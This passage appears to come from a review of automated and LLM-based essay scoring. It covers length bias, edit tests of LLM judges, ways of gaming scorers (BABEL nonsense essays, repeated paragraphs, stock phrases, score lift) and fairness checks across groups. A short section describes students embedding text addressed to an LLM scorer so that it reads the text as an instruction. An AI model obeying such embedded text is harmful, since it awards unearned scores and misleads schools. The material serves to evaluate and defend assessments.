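where $\bar{m}$ is the average of the three LLM scores and the final score depends on which band $s$ falls into. Take an essay that all three LLMs score 3. With this formula and its cut-points, it gets a 3 if it has 400 words, a 4 if it has 600 and a 5 if it has 900. The 610-word essay in the diploma example got its calibrated 4 in this way. Under Oregon's rule, a more concise student with the same LLM scores would have been denied a diploma.

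The formula agrees better with human raters but may be a worse measure of writing. Rangel and Davalos suggest that models which give length less weight may be closer to what the rubric describes, and they advise against using length as a feature in consequential decisions. They recommend reporting how well length alone would have done, so that a buyer could see that the combined scorer's 0.758 is only 0.07 higher than the result from counting words.

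### A test with two kinds of edit

Editing can reveal more than whether a scorer overvalues length. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose testing an LLM judge with two kinds of edit. The verdict should stay the same when an edit preserves the construct, and it should change when a small edit changes the construct. They define two rates:

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{construct preserved}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{construct changed}).$$

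A tester needs both $S$ and $R$, because a useless judge can score perfectly on either one. A judge that gives everything the same verdict has an $S$ of 1 and an $R$ of 0, and a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has the reverse. Most earlier research on bias in LLM judges measured only $S$.

The construct in the experiment was whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence allows. Some edits widened a claim, for instance by extending it to more people. Others made it more confident, for instance by deleting "may". The control edits changed only the format, register or clause order. One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people who didn't know which version was the original then judged whether each edit had made the claim stronger. Of 478 edited items, 246 that changed the claim and 96 that preserved it passed this check.

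Chen and colleagues then tested seven judges from other model families. They asked each judge for a grade and chose the cut-off that turned grades into verdicts, so that every judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the control edits. On average, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the control edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, changing its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that mattered. On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 38.3% of the edits that widened a claim and 26.2% of those that made it more confident. Deleting a hedge changed the verdict only 21.0% of the time. Most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, and the leading models of late 2026 may do better.

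Chen and colleagues planned to include padding among the control edits, but the three annotators couldn't agree that it left the claims unchanged, so the 94.5% doesn't cover length. Some of the padding plainly did change them, since a phrase like "as is well known" adds a claim. Anyone who pads essays to test a scorer will face the same difficulty, because the extra words must add nothing that a fair rater would credit.

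They also examined public sets of labels used to check LLM judges and related models. Most of these labels record which of two answers is better. A program that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting matched 55 to 67% of the labels in these paired comparisons, where guessing would match 50%. The highest figure, 67.4%, was for human votes. The makers of RewardBench, one of the sets, had tried to keep long answers from winning, so the rule "choose the shorter answer" was right for 59.7% of pairs. Part of a judge's agreement with such labels can therefore come from surface features rather than the quality the labels are meant to record.

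This research concerns judges that evaluate models' output, and it included no student work. Essays would also need different edits. Deleting one hedge shouldn't change a score on a 1-to-6 scale, but removing the evidence for the main argument probably should. Correcting the spelling would be a suitable control for the state that defined its construct as building and supporting an argument.

### What happens when researchers edit students' answers

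Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, ran experiments of this kind on real answers from 318 students. The students had read or watched scenarios, such as a quarrel between the leaders of a group project, and written what they would do. The test is meant to measure skills like collaboration, so spelling and style are irrelevant. The scorer used GPT-5-series models to identify relevant features in an answer and a regression to weight them. Walsh and Ivan altered 545 answers in various ways and rescored them on the 1-to-5 scale. The originals averaged 3.11.

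| Change to the answers | New average score |
|---|---|
| Whole answer repeated | 2.82 |
| Sentence added that names the skill being tested | 3.09 |
| Description of the scenario added | 3.12 |
| Stock phrase added about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 |
| Random errors in 30% of characters | 2.98 |
| Rewritten at about a third-grade reading level | 2.89 |
| Rewritten at about a thirteenth-grade reading level | 3.22 |
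| Matched with another question about the same skill | 2.38 |
| Matched with a question about a different skill | 1.69 |

Length alone did not raise this scorer's scores. Adding a description of the scenario made answers 77% longer but barely changed the average score, and repeating the whole answer lowered it. In an earlier study that Walsh and Ivan cite, the same repetition had raised scores from a different kind of language model by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Misspellings also had little effect on their scorer, even when a human would have struggled to read the text. An LLM may be fairer than people in this respect, because other research has found that spelling errors influence trained raters.

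The reading-level results are harder to interpret. The average score was 0.33 points higher for the most complex versions than for the simplest. That could be a reward for sophisticated wording, which shouldn't affect the score. But an LLM did the rewriting, and its simplest versions averaged 42 words instead of 54, so they may have lost some content. An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out.

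The off-topic answers are a version of the second half of the two-sided test, and the scorer responded strongly to them. But a mismatched answer is a very large change, and the experiment doesn't show whether the scorer would detect a plan for the group project that sounds cooperative but wouldn't work. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that runs the test, and they studied only one scorer, which they had designed to ignore writing quality.

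*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that LLMs often marked grammar and conventions, such as punctuation, more harshly than human raters did. Grammar can be part of the skill a writing test measures, so the LLMs were applying a stricter standard to part of that skill rather than measuring something irrelevant. This would matter most for students whose ideas are better than their grammar. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) argues that children's writing is a particular risk because it differs from most of the text LLMs learn from, so small differences in wording or punctuation can change a score.

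Help from AI creates a different problem, because a scorer could judge an essay's wording perfectly and still be wrong about the student's skill. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), an LLM rated applicants' essays on seven dimensions, including grammar, style and clarity. The researchers weighted these dimensions to predict admissions officers' ratings. Essays written with AI scored higher on this measure, although, judging by the title, they were also penalized.

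### What No More Marking's AI judges reward

No More Marking, a British company, runs writing assessments in which judges see two pieces of work and choose the better one. After the company had used AI judges for about a year, Christodoulou and Wheadon, its director of education and chief executive, argued in *The black box of AI assessment* that these judges broadly reward the same qualities as people do. The AI judges agreed with human judges on 82 to 83% of comparisons of creative writing, while two humans agreed on about 85%. When the company divided schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results were about equally consistent from one session to the next. The AI judgments of Australian pupils in years 2 to 6 also showed the expected pattern of fast early progress that later slows.

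A word counter might pass all three of these checks to some extent. Older children generally write more, and a child who writes a lot in one session may well do so in the next. Christodoulou and Wheadon mention that an AI could, in an extreme case, be measuring only length. They don't report comparing essays of the same length or testing edited essays, so their evidence can't rule out that the scores depend partly on length.

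Christodoulou also reads the scripts on which human and AI judges disagree most, and attributes most of these disagreements to people pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. This is useful evidence about the human judges, since handwriting is irrelevant to composition. But if humans and AI both overvalue length, they will agree about long essays, so reviewing disagreements won't reveal the mistake. Christodoulou has found no systematic way to deceive the judges, though the company still lists adversarial tests among its next steps.

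No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* reports that in a history assessment, essays with more false statements got better scores on average. The company attributes this to longer, more ambitious answers leaving more room for mistakes, and it had seen something similar before it used AI. If so, deducting a mark for each false statement could penalize the better historians. Dividing the number of false statements by essay length, as e-rater does with grammatical errors, would help, but students could then reduce the penalty for a serious mistake by adding safe sentences.

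In its guide to *AI-enhanced custom tasks*, the company advises teachers who worry about well-written nonsense to give the AI clear criteria, on the grounds that it judges what it is told to judge. Clear criteria are sensible, but the research on LLMs that substitute their own criteria suggests that teachers should also test the result. They could add a few false statements to a good history essay, without changing its style or length, and see whether it starts losing comparisons.

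### Whether written reasons show what drove the score

Irrelevant influences are much harder to detect because an LLM's written reasons can't be trusted. The reasons usually concern evidence and organisation, as a teacher's would, so they are easy to believe.

Similarity between an LLM's rationales and those of human raters doesn't show that the LLM based its scores on the reasons it gave. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) uses a statistical measure of this similarity. An LLM that has learned how teachers justify a 3 could write a very similar justification for a 3 it gave because the essay was short.

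Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, used a more direct test. Their models scored the quality of teachers' feedback to pupils in transcripts of mathematics lessons. The researchers also asked LLMs to list the ten sentences that most influenced the score, then deleted those sentences one at a time and scored the transcript again. If the list was right, the score should have changed noticeably, but the effects were limited and inconsistent. Deletions had larger and more coherent effects when the researchers chose the sentences with SHAP, a method that estimates each sentence's contribution from how a model's output changes when parts of the input are missing. They applied SHAP to smaller models that they had trained for the task, so the comparison isn't purely between two kinds of explanation, but the LLMs' lists were still a poor guide to which sentences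 affected the score.

A scorer that gives separate marks for grammar, vocabulary and argument seems to offer a more precise explanation. In *Inside the Scorer*, Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) examined the internal activity of 25 small open-weight models to see whether such criteria work separately. They took good answers from an English test for Taiwanese college students and had an LLM make each one worse in a single respect, such as grammar. They compared a model's internal activity on the two versions to find a pattern associated with grammar, then added that pattern to the model's activity while it scored an essay with bad grammar.

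Adding the pattern for grammar raised the grammar score, as expected if the pattern represents good grammar, but adding the pattern for a different criterion, such as vocabulary, raised it almost as much. Across the experiment, the matching pattern raised scores by only 0.0074 points more than a non-matching one, a difference of less than 2% of its effect. The pattern for spelling and punctuation had the largest effect overall, while the one for relevance of argument had no detectable effect. In these models, a low mark for grammar might therefore reflect a general assessment that depends heavily on spelling.

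Deployed scorers may behave differently from the models Huang and colleagues tested, which had not been trained to follow instructions and were no larger than about 10 billion parameters. The models' scores also agreed only modestly with human ones. The researchers point out that human raters let an overall impression affect their marks for separate criteria, so the models may have reproduced a human habit. Even so, the marks would be no more independent of each other, and a student who spent a month on grammar because of a grammar mark might be working on the wrong thing.

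An LLM's written reason for a score is still useful as a testable hypothesis. If the reason given for a 3 is thin evidence, a teacher can add better evidence to one copy of the essay, correct only the spelling in another, and have both scored again. If the copy with corrected spelling rises to a 4 and the copy with better evidence stays at 3, thin evidence was probably not the reason for the original score.

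## How people change their work once a machine scores it

Developers usually check an automated scorer on essays that students wrote for human readers. Those students had no reason to add long words or extra paragraphs for a machine to count, so these features appeared mostly in good writers' essays. Once students know that software will score them, they can add these features without writing any better. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, compares this to a house with a large library, whose owner is probably well read but could have hired a decorator to buy books by the foot.

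Padding can make essay length a worse measure of skill. Suppose the length of an essay is $L = q + e$, where $q$ is the student's skill and $e$ is everything else that affects length, such as typing speed. If the two are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, length correlates with skill at $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. If half of the students, strong and weak alike, then learn to pad their essays by 2 units, the padding adds a variance of $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 2^2 = 1$, and the correlation falls to $1/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58$.

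If the other half learn to pad too, the correlation returns to 0.71, because everyone has gained the same amount. But every essay is now 2 units longer than those the developers used to set the scale, so some students pass who would have failed before. Any student who refuses to pad scores lower than equally skilled classmates. An agreement study done before the padding began could not detect these effects.

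### Experts try to deceive e-rater

Before ETS used e-rater on the GRE, its researchers asked people to deliberately write essays whose measured features would not reflect the writer's skill. For *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001) recruited 27 writers, including students, linguistics professors, ETS writing assessment specialists and the coordinator of a university language centre. The writers received a description of how e-rater worked, including the cue words it looked for. For each of two GRE questions, they tried to write one essay that e-rater would score too high and one that it would score too low. Two trained readers also scored the essays, without knowing whether each one was meant to score too high or too low.

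ETS's *Understanding Automated Scoring* summarises the results. The writers produced 63 essays. They expected e-rater to score 30 of them too high and were right about 26. For eight of those 26, e-rater's score was at least two points above the average human score, on a scale from 1 to 6. They expected it to score 24 too low and were right about only 10, none of which it scored more than two points too low. The most successful way to get too high a score was to repeat the same paragraphs several times. Other writers rambled or argued illogically but used complex sentences and words that suited the topic.

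Overscoring was probably easier because a writer could supply what e-rater counted without thinking carefully about the topic. To get an essay underscored, a writer had to impress experienced readers without the vocabulary and structure that e-rater rewarded, and good writing usually has some of both. E-rater may also have scored these odd essays too high in general. It did not underscore 14 of the 24 essays written to score too low, so some of the 26 essays that it overscored as intended may owe little to the writers' tricks.

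In a related study, about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays without trying to mislead anyone. E-rater came within a point of the human raters on 93% of those essays, compared with about 65% of the 63 essays by writers invited to trick it. Agreement between two human raters fell much less, from 99% to 92%. Few real test takers write like the invited writers, so 65% isn't an estimate of how e-rater would do in an exam, but nobody could have predicted the drop from the 93% figure.

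### BABEL and the ETS detector

Defenders of automated scoring replied that experts might game the software but students could not. To test this, Perelman and three undergraduates built a program in 2014 called the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, over four weekly meetings. It takes up to three keywords and produces nonsense essays full of rare words. E-rater gave 6 out of 6 to one that included the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

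All four scoring engines the team could access gave BABEL's essays high scores. To test e-rater, Perelman paid to use a GRE practice website. Of the 38 essays scored there, 16 got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4. The automatic comments on such essays praised their "clear and insightful position".

Perelman's list of scores in *BABEL Generator* also gives the length of each essay. This is useful evidence in the dispute over length because none of BABEL's essays had any meaning, whereas longer student essays may also be better. Of the 21 essays with more than 950 words, 14 got a 6, compared with only two of the 17 shorter ones. Perelman had made each longer essay by shuffling together paragraphs from two shorter ones. The only submission that e-rater rejected had 1,071 words, which was over the limit.

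Cahill and colleagues responded by building a program to tell BABEL essays from student essays. They generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays and collected student essays with a similar range of e-rater scores. They trained the program on 80% of these essays, using e-rater's own feature values. It made no mistakes on the remaining 41,260 essays.

They then ran the detector on 434,656 essays from real high-stakes tests to see whether it would flag honest students. Adding up the numbers in their table shows that it flagged 90, or about one essay in 5,000. The abstract gives 76, but that figure covers only one of the five writing tasks. Human raters had judged 58 of the 90 unscorable, given 31 a score of 1, and given one a 2. In a high-stakes test, a flag would send the essay to another human rater, so the detector would do honest writers almost no harm.

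The detector's perfect accuracy came on an easy test set, because BABEL's words are so rare that its essays and the students' essays did not overlap at all on e-rater's measure of vocabulary. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that an essay with some nonsense mixed into reasonable text would be harder to identify. The detector also did not change the essays' scores. A 2016 version of e-rater with extra features, including one for coherence, scored many BABEL essays lower than before but still far too high. On a task that asked students to compare two sources, nearly all the BABEL essays still got a 5.

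Perelman called the detector "a solution in search of a problem" because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. He had built BABEL only to expose the engines' reliance on countable proxies for good writing. He thought the detector would almost certainly miss essays by students who had memorised rare words and inflated their prose, which they can do in an exam.

Perelman showed that e-rater could give its top score to a meaningless essay, so a high score was not in itself evidence of reasoning, even if no student ever submits such an essay. But BABEL, the program that wrote his essays, has an enormous vocabulary and is a poor guide to what a nervous student can do in 30 minutes, and he had no data on students who had tried to fool e-rater. Cahill and colleagues showed that ETS could exclude BABEL's essays with almost no effect on honest writers, but that does not answer the objection that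 e-rater scores proxies for reasoning.

Another part of the ETS study came closer to answering it. The researchers used word embeddings, which give related words similar numbers, to calculate the average similarity of all pairs of words in each essay. BABEL's essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096, depending on the task, and students' essays between 0.103 and 0.135. The two groups hardly overlapped on four of the tasks but overlapped considerably on the comparison of sources. An illogical essay that stayed on topic would probably pass this check too, because its words would be related.

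On the real GRE a human reads every essay, so complete nonsense would get a low human score and go to a second human, but modest score inflation is harder to stop. In 2013 e-rater served only as a check on the human score, but the ETS web page that Perelman quotes in 2020 says the final score was the average of the two if they closely agreed. If a one-point gap counts as close agreement, padding that raises the e-rater score by a point can raise the final score by half a point, and neither the human check nor the BABEL detector prevents this.

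### Measuring what a trick gains

The synonym experiment in *On the Vulnerability of Automated Scoring to Construct-Irrelevant Response Strategies (CIRS)* (Bejar, Flor and colleagues, 2014) tested a milder trick than BABEL's, and most e-rater scores did not change. Perelman objects that it replaced at most 5% of the words, or 10 in a 200-word essay. BABEL's essays are full of rare words. A well-drilled student might use more substitutions than the synonym experiment but fewer rare words than BABEL, and neither experiment tested essays in that range.

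Higgins and Heilman (2014), in *Managing What We Can Measure*, proposed a general way to measure how susceptible a scorer is. The tester alters a set of responses in a way that does not improve their content, scores them again and calculates the average gain. An ETS patent by Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines*, calls this gain the score lift:

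$$\text{lift} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left[S(t(R_i)) - S(R_i)\right],$$

where $R_i$ is a response, $t$ is the alteration and $S$ is the score. Since students can combine tricks, the patent also covers combinations. Two amounts of repetition and two amounts of vocabulary copied from the question already make eight cases to test, four with one trick and four with both.

Higgins and Heilman tried three tricks on three open-source engines for scoring short answers: making the answers longer, reusing words from the question, and adding general academic words. Cahill and colleagues recount that some of these simple changes had a large effect and that susceptibility varied greatly between engines. Higgins and Heilman concluded that nobody could estimate an engine's susceptibility from its design and settings alone.

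The same calculation works for LLM scorers. In Walsh and Ivan's experiment, the stock phrase about being respectful raised scores by an average of 0.17 points. The standard deviation of the scores also fell, from 1.17 to 1.02, which suggests that the phrase helped weak answers more than strong ones. If so, the phrase could matter more at a low pass mark than the average gain implies.

Lift is the average gain when everyone uses a trick. If only one student in ten uses a trick with a lift of 0.5, the group's average score rises by about 0.05, and a testing agency that monitors averages would probably not notice. But the students who use it would typically gain half a point over classmates who write equally well.

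### Text addressed to the scorer

Students can manipulate LLM scorers in a way that didn't work on e-rater. E-rater only measured an essay's sentences, but an LLM receives the rubric and the essay together as text and may treat something in the essay as an instruction. Text addressed to the scorer can therefore change a score without showing anything about the student's skill, and a person who looks at the essay later may not notice that text.

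Walsh and Ivan got good results with other tricks but did not test text addressed to the scorer, so their results don't show how often their system would resist it. The separate formula that turns the LLM's findings into a score may limit the damage, but a misled LLM could still report features that aren't there. Developers have misjudged such risks before. In 2020, Ding, Riordan and colleagues reported in *Don't take "nswvtnvakgxpm" for an answer* that an earlier generation of short-answer scorers was surprisingly vulnerable to irrelevant answers.

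A vendor could report how often attempts to manipulate a score fail, but a buyer would also need to know how many people might try. If 98% of attempts fail and 1,000 students make one attempt each, about 20 get a score they did not earn. If students can practise on the same model at home, they can find out in advance which attempts succeed, and the 98% figure no longer applies to them.

### Honest adaptation

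People also change their work for a machine without meaning to cheat. They guess what will score well and emphasise that, as they might for an unfamiliar teacher. This is harder to deal with than nonsense or hidden instructions, because a detector has nothing improper to find.

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, report 12 studies with 13,342 participants, most of whom learned that either an AI or a human would assess them. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how they would approach an unspecified task. Those who expected an AI assessor described their approach as more analytical (6.00 vs. 5.59 on a 7-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 vs. 4.82) than those who expected a human. They were also more likely to believe that their assessor prioritized analytical qualities.

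Those answers had no consequences, but in a later experiment 1,789 people were competing for places in a real research pool. They ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to 10 if all four are at the top, 18 if the mix is even, and 26 if all four are at the bottom. The median was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for people who expected an algorithm, a small difference equivalent to moving one analytical quality up past two intuitive ones.

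In another experiment, participants who described themselves without expecting any assessment averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People therefore adjusted their self-descriptions for both, but more than twice as much for an AI.

Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer that required a score above 6, and calculated that 27% of participants would be selected only if an AI assessed them. Other thresholds gave similar patterns. Part of this difference may be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always answer the same questions the same way twice.

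The effect depended on what people believed about AI. Participants who first wrote down why they might be wrong about an algorithm's strengths ranked the qualities much as people did for a human assessor. The effect was smaller, but still present, when participants were told that an AI would assess the early stages and a human would make the final decision.

Disclosure laws may change the behaviour that an assessment is meant to observe. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior* (2025) recommends telling candidates what the AI evaluates. For a writing test, this would let students work from the rubric instead of guessing how the machine scores. The advice is safe only if the scorer follows the rubric. If it relies on countable features instead, disclosing them would show students how to inflate their scores.

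*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) tested whether people write differently when they expect an AI to grade them. In the experiment, 208 people were paid to caption 20 photographs each, and were told that the grader would be either ChatGPT or a graduate student. They earned a dollar for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. People who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, compared with 229) and spent less time on them (85 seconds, compared with 94). They pasted in text for 20.1% of captions, compared with 10.4% in the other group.

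It is less clear that their captions were worse. ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded every caption out of 9. ChatGPT gave a lower average to the captions written for it, 6.05 compared with 6.32 for those written for a human. The human graders slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, by 5.07 to 4.97. However, they gave about one extra point per 100 characters, and the captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer. That should have raised their scores by about 0.22 points, but the difference was only 0.10. At equal length, both ChatGPT and the human graders rated the captions written for ChatGPT lower. This suggests that people took less care, but it doesn't make the captions worse overall, because writing more was part of what the participants did differently.

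ChatGPT gave about half a point per 100 characters, half as much as the human graders did, so the participants were mistaken if they wrote more because they expected a machine to reward quantity. Their behaviour would still be a problem for validation. If a company tested ChatGPT on captions written for human graders, those captions would be shorter than the ones ChatGPT would receive in practice and would involve about half as much pasting.

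### Learning the skill or learning the scorer

Machine scoring can also change teaching. Measurement specialists call a test's effect on how people teach, study or write "washback". The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) argues in *Machine Scoring Fails the Test* that machine scoring compels teachers to neglect what matters most in writing in order to teach what matters least. This is a prediction based on what older scoring engines counted, and confirming it would require evidence from actual lessons.

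A tutor explains in TOEFL Resources' *A few more e-rater notes* how teachers prepare students with ready-made sentences that fit many questions. ETS researchers quoted by Perelman thought that memorised passages from coaching schools might partly explain why e-rater scored some GRE essays higher than humans did. A human might recognise such a passage as slightly off topic, while e-rater would reward its grammar and structure. ETS developed more specific versions of its GRE questions to deal with memorised answers.

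Students wrote to a formula long before machines scored them. Perelman cites a 1983 report by Bruffee about human-read placement essays at Brooklyn College. A whole batch of the essays used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers noticed the pattern, whereas an engine that rewards transition words would have given credit for it. But none of these accounts compares the same schools before and after they introduced automated scoring, so it is unclear how much automated scoring changes students' writing beyond the effect of being tested.

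Practising for a scorer can teach students something useful. If an LLM gives low scores to essays with weak evidence, a student who responds by finding better evidence learns something about writing, even if she only wanted a higher score. But another student might raise her score by the same amount by including a phrase that the LLM happens to score highly, which teaches her only about the scorer.

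To tell these cases apart, a school could check whether the improvement also appears with different readers and on a different task. Suppose a class's average LLM score rises by 0.8 points over a year. Trained readers then score the same essays on the same scale, without knowing which were written first, and find a gain of 0.3. On history papers that the students never submitted to the LLM, the readers find a gain of 0.1. Much of the 0.8 would then probably come from students learning what the LLM rewards, provided the LLM had not become more lenient.

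The history papers are a stricter test than the original essays, where human readers may reward some of the same formulas. But even real improvement carries over only partly to a different kind of writing, so the school would also need a similar class whose essays only humans had graded, to see how much of an ordinary year's progress in English shows up in history.

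## Score differences between groups of test takers

Students differ in the coaching they get and the English they grow up speaking, so a scorer's mistakes can hurt one group more than another. But groups can also differ in average score because their schools taught them unequally, and accurate scores would reflect that difference. Researchers can therefore ask three questions about a gap between groups, each with its own measure.

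### What a gap can mean

The simplest question is whether the groups differ in average score. If $\bar{M}_A$ and $\bar{M}_B$ are the average machine scores of groups A and B, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, the raw gap is

$$\frac{\bar{M}_A - \bar{M}_B}{s}.$$

According to Messick, a score gap between groups counts against the validity of the scores only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell whether it does.

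Testing agencies often check whether machine scores differ from human scores more for one group than for another. They calculate the standardized mean difference (SMD) between machine and human scores for each group. A positive value means that the machine scored the group higher, on average, than the human raters did. Because the SMD compares machine scores with human scores, it doesn't show any gap between groups that is present equally in both.

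What most people mean by fairness is that students with equal skill get equal scores. If $T$ is a student's skill, the conditional bias at skill level $t$ is

$$b(t) = E[M \mid T=t, A] - E[M \mid T=t, B],$$

which should be 0 at every level. No one can observe $T$, so analysts need a substitute. They can use an estimated true score or, on a test with other questions, match students on their answers to those and see whether matched students from the two groups do equally well on the essay. If they don't, the essay question shows differential item functioning.

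### How a biased scorer passes the usual check

Suppose that human raters mark down African American English, as the LLM did in the earlier hypothetical case. A state tests 100 students who speak African American English and 100 who don't. In each group, 50 essays have arguments that deserve a 4 and 50 deserve a 3, but the raters give a 3 to 20 of the first group's better essays because of the dialect. Scorer X learned from these raters and gives the same scores. Scorer Y gives every essay the score it deserves.

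| Average score | African American English speakers | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| Deserved | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Human raters | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Scorer X | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Scorer Y | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Scorer X has a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0 in both groups, so it passes the SMD check. But among students whose essays deserve a 4, its average score is 3.6 for speakers of African American English and 4.0 for the others. With a pass mark of 4, it passes 30 speakers of African American English and 50 other students.

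Scorer Y gives essays of equal quality the same score but fails the check. Its average for the first group is 0.2 points above the human raters' average. Dividing that by 0.49, the standard deviation of all 200 human scores, gives a standardized mean difference (SMD) of 0.41, which is above the usual limit of 0.15. A state that relied on this check would buy the biased scorer instead of the fair one.

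An estimated true score would not reveal a penalty against one group if most trained raters apply the same penalty. Comparing students with similar multiple-choice scores might reveal it, because no rater judges those answers. But a difference in their writing scores could also mean that one group writes less well than it reads.

### E-rater on the GRE

*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) collects summaries of several detailed comparisons ETS has published of e-rater with human raters. In one, Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali (2012) sampled about 3,000 essays from each of the test's two writing tasks, in which people discuss a general issue or analyse someone else's argument.

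Most groups got almost the same average score from e-rater as from humans, but test takers from mainland China averaged 3.74 from e-rater and 3.29 from humans on the issue task. On the argument task, African American test takers averaged about 3.1 from e-rater and 3.3 from humans. In every gender and ethnic group, e-rater's scores on the issue task correlated with a human rater's more closely than two human raters' scores correlated with each other. This is limited evidence of fairness, because adding a point to every score in a group would leave the correlation unchanged.

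Ramineni, Williamson and Weng then looked for the causes. They sampled 1,000 responses to each of 101 issue questions and 114 argument questions from 2009 and 2010. These are some of their results for the issue task, where a positive difference means that e-rater gave the higher score:

| Group | Essays | Human average | E-rater average | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 4,005 | 2.96 | 3.41 | +0.68 |
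| Taiwan | 672 | 2.76 | 2.73 | −0.06 |
| India | 7,887 | 2.99 | 3.06 | +0.09 |
| African American | 6,263 | 3.53 | 3.46 | −0.09 |
| Hispanic | 5,401 | 3.72 | 3.68 | −0.05 |
| Asian (ethnic group) | 8,746 | 3.50 | 3.59 | +0.09 |
| White | 56,058 | 4.00 | 3.97 | −0.04 |

The study found no differences of concern by gender. Its table shows that human raters scored white test takers 0.47 points higher on average than African American test takers, and e-rater scored them 0.51 points higher. Nearly all of the gap was present in the human scores, so comparing human and machine scores reveals little about it. These figures can't show how much of the gap came from schooling and how much from the raters.

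Bridgeman and colleagues doubted that language explained the result for mainland China, because people in Taiwan share the language and got no such advantage. They suspected the cause was the memorised passages that coaching schools teach. The advantage was smaller on the argument task, where generic text is harder to fit in, which is consistent with their explanation. A direct test would need to identify the memorised passages and score the essays without them.

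Ramineni and colleagues compared the essays' features and found that test takers in mainland China wrote longer essays than average and made more language errors, but e-rater gave them higher scores for organization and vocabulary. Five expert raters then rescored 403 essays by African American test takers and test takers in China and Taiwan, all from among those on which e-rater and humans had disagreed most. Their review suggested that e-rater penalized language errors too little, gave too much weight to length and occasionally gave too little weight to content.

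The experts also noticed that humans seemed to score by conditional rules, whereas e-rater adds up weighted features. For example, a human might give an essay no more than a 3 if its errors obscure its meaning. In e-rater's sum, extra length can make up for those errors. A group that writes long essays with many errors will then score higher with e-rater than with human raters, even if e-rater weights every feature correctly on average. In *Understanding Mean Score Differences Between the e‐rater Automated Scoring Engine and Humans*, Ramineni and Williamson (2018) considered whether the fault lay with e-rater, the human scoring or both, and found that the structure of the scale strongly influenced the human raters.

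Score differences between groups are part of the reason ETS chose to use e-rater only as a check on human scores for GRE essays. For each group, its researchers wanted the standardized mean difference (SMD) between e-rater and human scores to be within 0.05, and would accept up to 0.10. In their evaluation, the SMD reached 0.60 for test takers from China on the issue task and 0.18 for African American test takers on the argument task, where e-rater scored them lower than human raters did. Averaging the human and e-rater scores would have left half of each difference in the final scores. The researchers recommended a half-point difference between the two scores as the threshold for bringing in a second human rater, and found no group differences of concern in the resulting scores. But they expected 41% of issue essays and 47% of argument essays to need a second human rater.

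On the TOEFL, e-rater's score counted towards the result. TOEFL Resources reports that Chinese test takers had an advantage of 0.25 standard deviations, and that Arabic and Hindi speakers did worse with e-rater than with humans. It quotes ETS's rule that another human would read an essay only if the human and e-rater scores differed by at least 1.5 points on the 0-to-5 scale. Smaller differences therefore went into the reported score.

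### LLM scorers and students' ethnicity

In 2024, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang at ETS had GPT-4o score 13,121 argumentative essays by American students in grades 8 to 12, according to The Hechinger Report's description of their unpublished draft. They gave it the scoring guide but no sample essays. GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 on the six-point scale, compared with 3.7 from human raters. Asian American students averaged 4.3 from human raters and 3.2 from GPT-4o, about 1.1 points lower. For White, Black and Hispanic students, GPT-4o's averages were about 0.9 points lower than the human raters'.

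Johnson and Zhang did not know the reason, and GPT-4o is now an old model. One possibility is that it compressed the scale, since it gave only three essays a 6 and humans gave 732 essays a 6. Suppose its average score rises by two thirds of a point for each point on the human scale, whoever wrote the essay. If it gives 2.8 to essays that humans score 3.7, then it gives essays that humans score 4.3 an average of

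$$2.8 + \tfrac{2}{3}(4.3 - 3.7) = 3.2.$$

Asian American students had the highest human scores of any group, so compression alone could explain why they lost 0.2 points more than the other groups. But compression should also lower scores less in groups with lower human scores. If white, Black and Hispanic students had different human averages but all lost 0.9 points, something besides compression also affected their scores.

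Comparing students who have the same human score helps to separate these explanations. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (2024) tested nine older scoring methods. Four of them had errors that differed by race on at least one of the first three essay questions, but none had a significant difference once the comparison allowed for human scores. Compression would still do harm, because Asian American students would probably make up a disproportionate share of the strong writers it keeps from a top score.

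*Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide* (2025) later found smaller differences when it tested eight LLMs with sample essays in their prompts. Seven showed relatively little bias by race or age, and OLMo 2 was the exception. But some models' error rates differed between groups by up to 5% on two kinds of writing, commentaries and suggestions. For race, the paper compared only Asian and non-Asian writers, so its results could miss a model that scored Black students too low and white students too high.

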